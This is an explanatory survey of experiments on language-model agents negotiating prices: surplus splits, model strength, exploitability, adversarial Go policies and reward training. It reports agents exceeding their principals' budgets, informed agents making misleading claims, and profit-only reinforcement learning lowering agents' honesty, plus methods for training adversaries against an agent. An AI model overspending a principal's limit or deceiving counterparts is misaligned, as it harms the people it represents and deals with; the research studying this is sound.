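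When the same model plays both sides, a buyer's share of 91% can mean a strong buyer, a weak seller or both. Matches between the flagships helped distinguish these explanations. As a seller, Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the surplus against the other two. When Gemini-3-Pro played itself, the two sides split the surplus almost evenly, but against the other models it took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. GPT-5.2 took 55% as a buyer and 43% as a seller. For any two of these models, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. The experiment doesn't show what in the companies' training produces these differences.

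### What "patience" means in a prompt

In Rubinstein's model, the discount factor that determines how a side bargains also measures how much that side actually loses by waiting. Delegating to an AI agent separates the two, because the principal can put any discount factor in the agent's prompt, such as 0.9 or 0.4, regardless of its actual losses from delay. Those losses are practically nothing for an extra round between two programs, but could be large if the deal has to wait until Monday for someone to approve it.

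Liang and Xu call the discount factor in the prompt *strategic patience* and the principal's real cost of delay *economic patience*. Their figure of 21–34% depends on strategic patience, and they describe it as a stress test, not an estimate of what delay would cost a company. With both discount factors at 0.9, the agents took 3.39 rounds. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts and the payoffs, the agents took 4.02 rounds and created just as much surplus, none of which was lost to delay.

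A principal can therefore give its agent whichever discount factor gets the best result. When the seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt listed it as 0.9. This fits Rubinstein's formula, which gives a more patient player a larger share. But when the buyer's true discount factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more if the prompt understated the buyer's patience, contrary to the formula.

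These results may not carry over to real negotiations, because both agents saw both numbers. Changing one number could affect either agent's behaviour, or both. A real opponent wouldn't see the agent's prompt and would have little reason to believe what the agent said about its own patience.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A high-demand buyer in the supply game can try to get a better price by posing as a low-demand one. Liang and Xu used a separate model to classify each buyer's messages and reasoning, and found such posing in about 14% of high-demand buyers' turns. The rate was 9% when the buyer was very impatient and 18% when both sides were patient, even though in theory an impatient buyer has more reason to pose, because it would do worse if the seller knew the truth.

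Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested more directly whether agents benefit from what they know. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty, and each had its own randomly drawn priorities. Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to demand something in return for every concession and to offer the other side just enough to accept. A score of 0 means that a deal is no better than walking away, and 1 is the agent's ideal deal. These are the average scores for agents running on the model Qwen3-235B:

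| Who had the other side's list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller the buyer's priorities helped the buyer. With 100 negotiations per condition, the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain is too large for that. The buyer's gain was almost identical when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

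Agents given a list of the other side's priorities identified them accurately and early in their reasoning, and even agents without a list guessed them better than chance. But they gained little from this knowledge. When the two sides wanted different versions of a feature, such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its way in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the interior or the type of car didn't make up for it through the price, which differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way. The final price depended much more on the first price either agent named than on how much either side cared about price.

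Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down a trade before every offer, stating what they would give, what they would ask for, and why. This didn't help either. Among agents with lists, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment if the seller would give it $7,000 for the buyer's old car. The seller responded by offering accessories if the price of the old car went back down to $5,000. Each proposal makes sense by itself, but the seller ignored the down payment the buyer had offered.

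Cosentino and colleagues expect too much when they suggest that a strategic agent would push the other side down to the least it would accept. In theory, an agent needs to be able to make a credible final offer to do that, and these agents took turns making offers. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, bargainers know everything about each other and still split the surplus almost evenly if they are equally patient. But one would expect a seller with better information to gain at least something from it.

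Every agent's instructions included the line "Making a deal is important!" and advice to seriously consider offers that seemed reasonable. This may partly explain why the agents conceded so readily, but not why sellers gave away more than buyers, since both received the same advice.

### Bargaining power

A side with good alternatives and plenty of time should usually get a better deal than one that is desperate. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In an earlier experiment with the same limits, people agreed on a median price of $230,000, an even split of the $10,000 surplus. When four small OpenAI models each bargained against themselves, the median prices were between $225,000 and $228,500, so the buyer got most or all of the surplus.

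The researchers then wrote six scenarios in which one or both sides were strong or weak. A weak seller had to sell during a recession, for example, while a strong one had plenty of interest from buyers and no need to hurry. The prices mostly didn't reflect these differences. With GPT-4.1-mini, the median price was $232,500 whether the seller was strong or weak. With GPT-4o-mini, it was $225,000 in all six scenarios. With o4-mini, the weak seller got more than the strong one, $235,000 compared with $226,300.

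Some of this may come from how the researchers set up the scenarios. The buyers' prompts gave a target price of $225,000, which was also the seller's limit, so a buyer that insisted on $225,000 may have been following instructions. The scenarios also changed only the story, not either side's limit. Under Rubinstein's rules, a better alternative doesn't always affect the price. But the scenarios also changed the time pressure, which in theory should have moved the price.

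Shah and colleagues also argue that people pace their concessions more strategically than models do. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on prices, because it comes from fitting four-parameter curves to negotiations that lasted only about five turns.

### Comparison with people and a purpose-built program

People don't follow the theory exactly either. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with a program written for the task. Groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. Every player valued a green chip at 50 cents and a chip of each other colour at a private amount between 10 cents and $1. On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two decided whether to accept. The people kept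 the money they made.

The purpose-built program, which Qian and colleagues call a Bayesian agent, starts with a set of possible values for the other players' chips. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, taking into account the probability that someone accepts. After each response, it rules out the values that don't fit that response. If a player refuses two red chips for a green one, the program concludes that two red chips are worth no more to that player than a green one.

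This game is too complicated for anyone to have computed its equilibrium. The researchers instead calculated the largest total gain that was possible without making anyone worse off, and measured what share of it each group achieved:

| Colours in the game | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

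Private information can't explain all of the people's and language models' shortfall from 100%. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem is a reason to expect less than 100% from players with private values, but the Bayesian agents also had private values and achieved 73–80%.

GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, but it traded very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o gave away almost 1.8 chips for each one it received in the trades that others accepted. As the proposer, it gained an average of 44 cents per trade, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents asked for more and had more of their offers rejected.

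GPT-4o's generosity is consistent with how sellers behaved in the car negotiations, but these models are now old. Each group played only against its own kind, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the Bayesian agents' demands, or how much those agents could take from GPT-4o.

### How much depends on the set-up

All of these experiments use invented goods and particular prompts, and either could be causing the results. In the supply game, for example, a heading in the buyer's prompt mentions its "private advantage", and one in the seller's prompt mentions its "information disadvantage". These headings might help explain why buyers averaged 53.5% of the surplus when the equilibrium gives them 45%. They can't explain the differences between providers, because every model received the same prompts.

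Liang and Xu also tested whether their results depended on many of their other design choices. They removed the messages so that agents exchanged only numbers, removed discounting, doubled the retail price for OpenAI's models, changed the odds of high demand, and varied the model's size and amount of reasoning. The agents still created most of the possible surplus, took too long to agree, and made loss-making deals mainly when the model was weak. Without messages, they agreed 96.4% of the time and took 3.15 rounds on average.

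The way they divided the surplus was less stable. Liang and Xu report that the order of the three providers stays the same without messages, but their figures for the individual models don't fully support this. Without messages, buyers averaged 52% with OpenAI's models and 46% with Google's, which reverses the original order. The order did stay the same among the flagship models.

The set-up can matter a lot for a weaker model such as GPT-4o-mini. In the supply game, its buyers got 40% of the surplus with messages and 64% without. In the house sale, they typically got all of it. GPT-5.2's results varied far less. Its buyers got between 36% and 42%, with or without messages or discounting, and however much the model reasoned.

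Details that shouldn't matter had large effects in the house sale too. Each scenario came in two versions, with and without a description of the house and the prices of similar homes nearby. With the description, GPT-4.1-mini's median prices ranged from $230,000 to $233,800. Without it, the median was $225,000 in every scenario. The limits were the same in both versions, so the description alone shifted at least half of the $10,000 surplus from the buyer to the seller. Any claim that a particular model favours buyers or sellers should therefore state the prompt used.

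Experiments with invented goods probably overstate how well the agents would do in practice. The agents in the supply game had an exact formula for their profit, which Anthropic's book-swapping agents lacked.

The newest models in these four studies were GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, and OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones. The better models in the studies already made almost no loss-making deals, at least when a worthwhile deal existed. They did not reach agreement faster, though, and the flagship models took more rounds than the weakest ones.

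## Does the side with the more capable model get the better deal?

The side with the more capable model usually gets the better deal when both models come from the same company and one is clearly larger or more advanced. General capability predicts the winner much less reliably when the models come from different companies.

A more capable agent can help its principal in two ways. It can close a worthwhile deal that a weaker agent would have lost, which creates surplus, or it can get a better price, which only takes surplus from the other side. Experiments find both effects. But most leading models now close nearly every worthwhile deal, so they differ mainly in how much of the surplus they take.

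### A market with real belongings

The best evidence from trades in real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal*. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. AI agents representing the employees then traded in a Slack channel, where a program called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees couldn't intervene, and afterwards they handed over the actual goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

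Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and the employees didn't know which until they had completed a survey. Because the models were assigned at random, the better results of employees with Opus can't be due to keener traders choosing the better model.

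These are Anthropic's estimates of the difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
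| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price effects are large relative to the median price of $12. In the most striking case, the same broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

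These price effects are almost entirely a transfer between employees. Replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only an estimated 23 cents. The extra deals may not be a real gain either, because an Opus agent that buys a lamp stops someone else's agent from buying it. The all-Opus market that counted produced 186 deals, while the other three, one of which was also all-Opus, averaged 199. So there is no clear sign that giving everyone a better agent increased total trade.

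The price estimates are also less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals. Anthropic randomised the models but couldn't randomise which trades happened. It compared prices for the same item across markets, but Opus may have sold for more partly because it found keener buyers, which would benefit its principal without showing that it haggled better.

Employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. This is fairly telling because they could compare all four markets side by side, which a real customer couldn't do. But 28 people are too few to distinguish a 60% preference for Opus from no preference, so the survey doesn't show that people can't tell the difference.

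Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

The traders were coworkers who had volunteered and were spending their employer's money, and some told their agents to be nice to colleagues. Strangers trading with their own money might instruct their agents differently and care more about the result. The experiment also compared only two models, both from one company. Finally, a good price doesn't guarantee a good deal, since one agent bought its principal a snowboard he already owned.

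### A tournament between five models

Nobody knows exactly how much the ping-pong balls were worth to their buyer, so *Project Deal* can't show how the two sides divided the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues could measure the split because they assigned every agent a reservation price. Their tournament included DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings held 600 negotiations, one for each product in the same set, for a total of 15,000. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the products, but the agents didn't know which.

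If an agent writes "I could perhaps see $80 working", it's unclear whether it has made an offer, so the researchers gave the agents separate tools for chatting and for making, accepting or rejecting binding offers. Agents could also look up a product's past prices or end the talks. The seller always named the first price, and the talks lasted at most ten rounds.

These are the results for the 400 products where a worthwhile deal was possible, averaged over all five opponents. The shares cover only negotiations that ended in a deal.

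| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

Agents that demanded more did not always lose more deals. For example, o3 took the largest share and closed the most deals in both roles, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst on both measures as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did face some trade-off as a seller. It was the slowest to lower its price and lost the most sales, although its larger share more than made up for them.

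The differences between pairings were even larger. The buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 62% when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3 to 12% when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3.

Weaker buyers also kept a smaller share of the surplus on cheap products than on expensive ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% when its limit was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, while o3 kept between 44% and 50% across the whole range. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two sides' limits is wider for expensive products, which leaves more room for mistakes.

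### How a high opening price sorts buyers

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them, closing an average of 55% of the remaining gap to its reservation price in each round.

Suppose the bicycle's seller, with a limit of $60, follows this pattern exactly. It asks $180, then $114, $84 and $71. It doesn't know whether the buyer's limit is $120, $90 or $75, but the falling price can help it find out:

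1. At $180, all three kinds of buyer refuse.
2. At $114, a buyer with a limit of $120 can accept, and the seller gains $54.
3. If the buyer refuses, the seller asks $84. A buyer with a limit of $90 can accept, and the seller gains $24.
4. If the buyer refuses again, the seller asks $71. A buyer with a limit of $75 can accept, and the seller gains $11.

A fixed price of $71 would sell to all three buyers but gain only $11 per sale. A fixed price of $114 would gain $54 but sell only to the $120 buyer. A seller who opens high and then lowers the price can sell to all three and charge more to those who will pay more, which economists call *price discrimination*.

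This works only if buyers accept early. A $120 buyer who expected the price to reach $71 would wait, which is the reasoning behind the Coase conjecture. In the tournament, waiting did not directly reduce a buyer's payoff, although the seller could walk away and the talks ended after ten rounds. So a patient buyer should have done well against o3.

The results suggest that o3's share of the surplus depended at least partly on how firmly the buyer resisted. As the seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68% against another copy of itself. Both buyers had the same limits for the same products, so the difference wasn't due to what they were willing to pay. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up an average of 67% of its remaining room in each round, the most of any model, and its negotiations were the shortest.

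Every agent's prompt also recommended aggressive opening offers and gradually shrinking concessions. The tournament therefore partly measured how well each model followed this advice, and the ranking might change without it.

### Deals that should not have happened

For the 200 products where no worthwhile deal existed, any agreement meant a loss for at least one side. Such deals were rare in the tournament, despite Bergemann and colleagues' general warning about them. Averaged over all opponents, no model accepted a loss in more than 0.4% of these cases as a buyer or 2.3% as a seller. When a worthwhile deal did exist, every model made loss-making deals less than 1% of the time.

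Most of the failures happened when o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 sold to it at a loss 11.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.5%. Their overall averages imply that these three sellers never sold at a loss to any other buyer. o3 never accepted a loss when selling to itself. A weak agent may therefore seem reliable until it faces an opponent that bargains harder.

### Training smaller models to bargain

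Bergemann and colleagues also tried to teach bargaining to two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. These are the results for Qwen3-14B against GPT-4.1 when a worthwhile deal existed:

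| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of surplus as buyer | 23.3% | 44.8% | 22.0% |
| Deals closed as buyer | 97.3% | 71.8% | 95.5% |
| Share of surplus as seller | 39.4% | 58.0% | 40.2% |
| Deals closed as seller | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

Imitation taught the model to hold out for better terms. When the model was the buyer, this raised its overall take (its share multiplied by the deal rate) from about 23% to 32% of the available surplus. When it was the seller, it lost so many sales that its take fell from 38% to 29%. Reinforcement learning then returned the model almost to where it had started.

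Bergemann and colleagues attribute the losses to the reward. Its surplus component was zero whether the model walked away or accepted a loss, so training did little to discourage losses. The results for the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fit this explanation. When it sold to o3-mini and no worthwhile deal was possible, it accepted a loss in 4% of cases before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

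But this doesn't explain why the models' shares fell. Reinforcement learning reduced Qwen3-14B's overall take as a buyer from 32% to 21%, and Qwen3-8B's take in both roles, even though this part of the reward was meant to increase the surplus they captured. The reward also included points for valid tool calls and consistent offers, which may have had more influence.

Reinforcement learning can work much better than this. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), it raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 seller's share of the surplus from 5% to 70% and its deal rate from 36% to 83%, and it cut the rate of sales below cost from 15% to zero. Such training can evidently matter more than size. Llama 3.3, which has more than twice as many parameters but wasn't trained this way, took 16% of the surplus and had a 36% rate of sales below cost.

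### Why the role matters

Sellers got an average of 63% of the surplus in the Yale tournament, but the set-up helped them. The seller always named the first price. Both sides could look up the lowest past price, and the seller's limit was always 10–40% below it, so a deal near the usual market price gave the seller a comfortable gain.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), sellers also lost more than buyers from using a weak model. The researchers paired nine models to haggle over real electronics, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer opened the talks and had a budget that ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price.

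When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. GPT-3.5 was the weakest model, so this comparison might be unusual, but the pattern was similar with the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 on the other side:

| Model facing DeepSeek-R1 | Discount as buyer | Discount given as seller |
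|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |

Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 was on both sides, buyers with a weaker model paid 1–2% more and sellers with a weaker model received 7–14% less. These figures come from only 39 cases, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so they mostly describe property sales.

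The public retail price probably explains much of the difference. Even a weak buyer can use it as an upper limit, and a strong buyer got only 6% off it from a strong seller. No public price sets a lower limit for sellers, so a weak one can drop to its cost or below.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price, typically after telling the seller that their budget was higher. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did this. But buyers in general bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and the average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Many seem to have treated any price within their budget as good enough, although they were told to get the lowest price possible.

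Agents also sometimes exceeded their budgets. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer wanted to spend $500. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini had the limit stated in its prompt here, but it often accepted losses in Liang and Xu's supply game, where it had to calculate whether a contract was profitable.

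*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026) also found that sellers did better, but its results don't support the idea that a weak model always does more damage as the seller than as the buyer. The study tested five models on 111 tasks, from selling a used phone to buying a business. Its scoring formula implies that when one buyer faced one seller running on the same model, the seller took about 71% of the surplus with GPT-5.2 and 63% with Claude Opus 4.5.

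When different models faced each other, Qwen3-14B scored 82 as a seller, about the same as the leading models, but only 39 as a buyer, while the leading models scored 55–58. Llama-3.1-8B was close to the leading models as a buyer, with 53, but scored only 59 as a seller. These scores may come from very few negotiations, since both models had a deal rate of 87.5%, which could mean seven deals in eight attempts.

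Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained more advice on persuasive selling than on careful buying. They also suggest that the scoring may make selling easier, but their scoring formula treats buyers and sellers identically. They tested neither explanation.

Visible market prices may be part of the explanation, since the house-sale description that raised GPT-4.1-mini's prices included market prices. A general weakness at buying can't fully explain the result, because buyers did better than sellers in the supply game, the car negotiations and most of the house sales described earlier.

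The choice of model can also make a large difference to buyers. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business and buy stock from suppliers. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81. The scores varied four times as much between models as between types of supplier.

### When the stronger model loses

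The evidence that stronger models get better deals is most consistent when the models come from the same company. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. Larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 took a larger share than the smaller GPT-5-mini whether it was buying or selling. *Project Deal* also found that the stronger model got better deals.

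Comparisons between different companies' models are harder to interpret, partly because researchers don't always define strength independently of bargaining. Zhu and colleagues, for example, called DeepSeek-R1 strong because it had done well in their own negotiations. Their finding that weak agents lose money to it shows how much a weak negotiator can lose, but not that a model's general ability predicts who will win. In Liang and Xu's matches between companies' flagship models, Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller despite its high capability.

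Newer models show the same problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, tested 13 models as both buyers and sellers against a programmed opponent, whose offers and acceptances followed fixed rules. A language model only put its moves into words. This makes the comparison fairer than a tournament, because every model faced the same 1,800 situations. Deals were possible in 1,200 of them, with these results for a selection of the models:

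| Model | Deals closed | Share of possible surplus, counting failed talks as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its successor, and Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small model from Google, did better than GPT-5.5. Both differences are larger than the margins of error. GPT-4o-mini did worse than a simple program that moved 1% closer to its limit with each offer. In the 600 situations where no deal was worthwhile, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus agreed to one.

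Very weak models lose a lot of surplus by failing to close deals. *AgenticPay* found that Llama-3.1-8B reached agreement in only 51% of its tasks, and in almost half of its failures the two sides had come within $5 of each other. Stronger models close nearly all their deals and differ mainly in how they bargain. Zhang and colleagues found that each model opened and conceded in much the same way against different kinds of opponent. Some held firm after an ambitious opening, while others moved quickly towards the middle.

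Better understanding of language didn't reliably help either. All 13 models got less of the surplus when the opponent's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when the messages hid it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best bargainer overall, had one of the two largest drops, at about six percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drops to agents conceding too much in response to friendly messages and bargaining erratically under pressure.

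## How can one agent exploit another?

One agent exploits another by finding a predictable weakness in how it bargains and using it to get a better deal. The weakness may lie in the prices the other agent accepts, the claims it believes, or a habit of taking the first offer that arrives. Experiments have found all three in language-model agents. Agents did worse when they knew the other side's price limit, even though this should be a great advantage. Software can reliably keep an agent within its own price limit, but there is much less evidence that other safeguards work.

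### Measuring exploitability

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent can get against it than in equilibrium. Suppose the bicycle's seller accepts any price of $64 or more, which leaves it at least 10% of the $40 surplus. A buyer who knows this offers $64 and keeps 90%. With an even split, which is roughly what theory predicts when both sides are equally patient, the buyer would keep 50%. The seller's exploitability is therefore 40 percentage points, or $16.

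This seller can still have a good average score. If nine buyers in ten propose an even split and the tenth offers $64, the seller averages 46% of the surplus, even though any of those buyers could have bought the bicycle for $64. Exploitability depends on the worst opponent an agent could meet, so an average over the opponents it happened to meet doesn't measure it. The tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, for example, included no opponent trained to find a particular model's weaknesses.

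In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, which can serve as the baseline for measuring exploitation. Bargaining has many equilibria with different payoffs, so an analyst has to choose one as the baseline, such as the even split used here. Low exploitability also doesn't make an agent useful, since a seller that refuses every offer can't be exploited but never sells anything for its principal.

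### The lesson from Go

Nobody can compute the exact best response to a strategy in a game as large as Go, but how much any opponent wins against the strategy is a lower bound on how exploitable it is. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, applied this idea to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human.

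The researchers trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict the replies. The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats the Go program KataGo by steering the game into a position where it can capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo doesn't detect the threat in time. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

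In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a zero-sum game. KataGo's self-play evidently hadn't got there. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds.
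- They built a new Go program on a different type of neural network.

Newly trained adversaries beat all three. After the nine rounds, one adversary won 81% of games against the final defender at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The two kinds of extra training helped somewhat. The defended programs usually beat the old attacks, and new attacks took more computing power to find, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI. Since changing the network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only itself and has little reason to explore strategies it wouldn't use.

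Unlike a Go program, a bargaining agent can protect itself by walking away. But the method of attack carries over fairly easily, because it requires running the opponent many times and anyone can buy access to the commercial models that most agents use. An attacker usually wouldn't have the agent's private instructions, though, so practice against those models would be less realistic.

### Informed agents that got the worse price

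An agent should be able to exploit the other side more easily if it knows the other side's limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested this with five models, with the same model on both sides of each trade. The agents traded ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and sent a message at the same time. As in the sealed-price game, they traded at the midpoint once the two prices met or crossed.

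The experiment had four conditions: both agents knew both limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or neither did. An uninformed agent knew its own limit and the range the other agent's limit was drawn from. Each model played 80 negotiations per condition, for 1,600 in total across all models. In every condition, at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal.

When both sides knew both limits, they split the surplus fairly evenly. These are the average shares in the other conditions, counting failed talks as zero:

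| Model | Buyer's share, neither informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed | Seller's share, neither informed | Seller's share, only seller informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7% | 31.8% | 47.3% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7% | 35.1% | 45.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0% | 36.9% | 51.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0% | 33.4% | 56.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4% | 34.5% | 59.6% | 41.7% |

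Telling an agent the other side's limit reduced the agent's own share in all ten comparisons, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Theory predicts that this information should increase its share, at least if the agent can hold out or make a final offer. Similarly, in the car negotiations described earlier, giving the seller a list of the buyer's priorities helped the buyer.

The informed agents tried to use their advantage. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose lowest acceptable price was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie and 1 is misleading but technically true. The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, but still got the better price.

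These honesty scores are rough. One of the researchers scored 20 of the negotiations, exactly matched GPT-5.2's score only 27% of the time, and was stricter on average. The prices don't depend on these scores.

The offers show why misleading the other side brought no gain. Uninformed agents typically opened about a fifth of the way into the other side's range, measured from the end that favored them. As a result, 66% of uninformed buyers' opening offers and 71% of uninformed sellers' were beyond the other side's limit. When both sides knew both limits, only 5–7% of opening offers were. Informed agents facing an uninformed opponent opened slightly less ambitiously and then conceded more.

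To see the effect in dollars, take a bag of rice with a seller's limit of $1.60 and a buyer's limit of $2.60, and apply the average opening and final offers across the five models:

| | Buyer's first and last offers | Seller's first and last offers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both informed | $1.72, $2.08 | $2.48, $2.05 | about $2.07 |
| Only seller informed | $1.31, $1.96 | $2.42, $1.92 | $1.94 |

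The uninformed buyer opens with a bid that the seller can't accept. The seller knows this buyer can afford $2.60, so it could refuse to go below, say, $2.40, but it lowers its price by 50 cents instead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining, because the buyer's ignorance works like a commitment to a tough position.

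They also suggest that informed agents settle because they know a worthwhile deal exists. That is less convincing, because the two sides' ranges never overlapped, so uninformed agents could also work out that such a deal existed.

Messages explained only part of the uninformed agents' advantage. When GPT-5.2 agents exchanged only prices, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half and the uninformed seller's barely changed. The researchers observed the opening offers but didn't vary them, so those offers are a likely but unproven cause. An extreme first offer was fairly safe in this experiment, but it would be riskier against an opponent that might conclude no deal was possible and leave.

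### Training an agent on profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small model that didn't show the strange effect of information before this training. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero without a deal, and didn't take honesty into account. They trained a buyer against a frozen, untrained seller, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo in essentially the same way, so the results also indicate how exploitable the untrained model is.

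The researchers used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each update differently. These are the changes when only the trained side knew both limits:

| | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price after training the buyer, as a share of the surplus | 45 points lower | 46 points lower |
| Buyer's honesty score | 0.35 lower | 0.36 lower |
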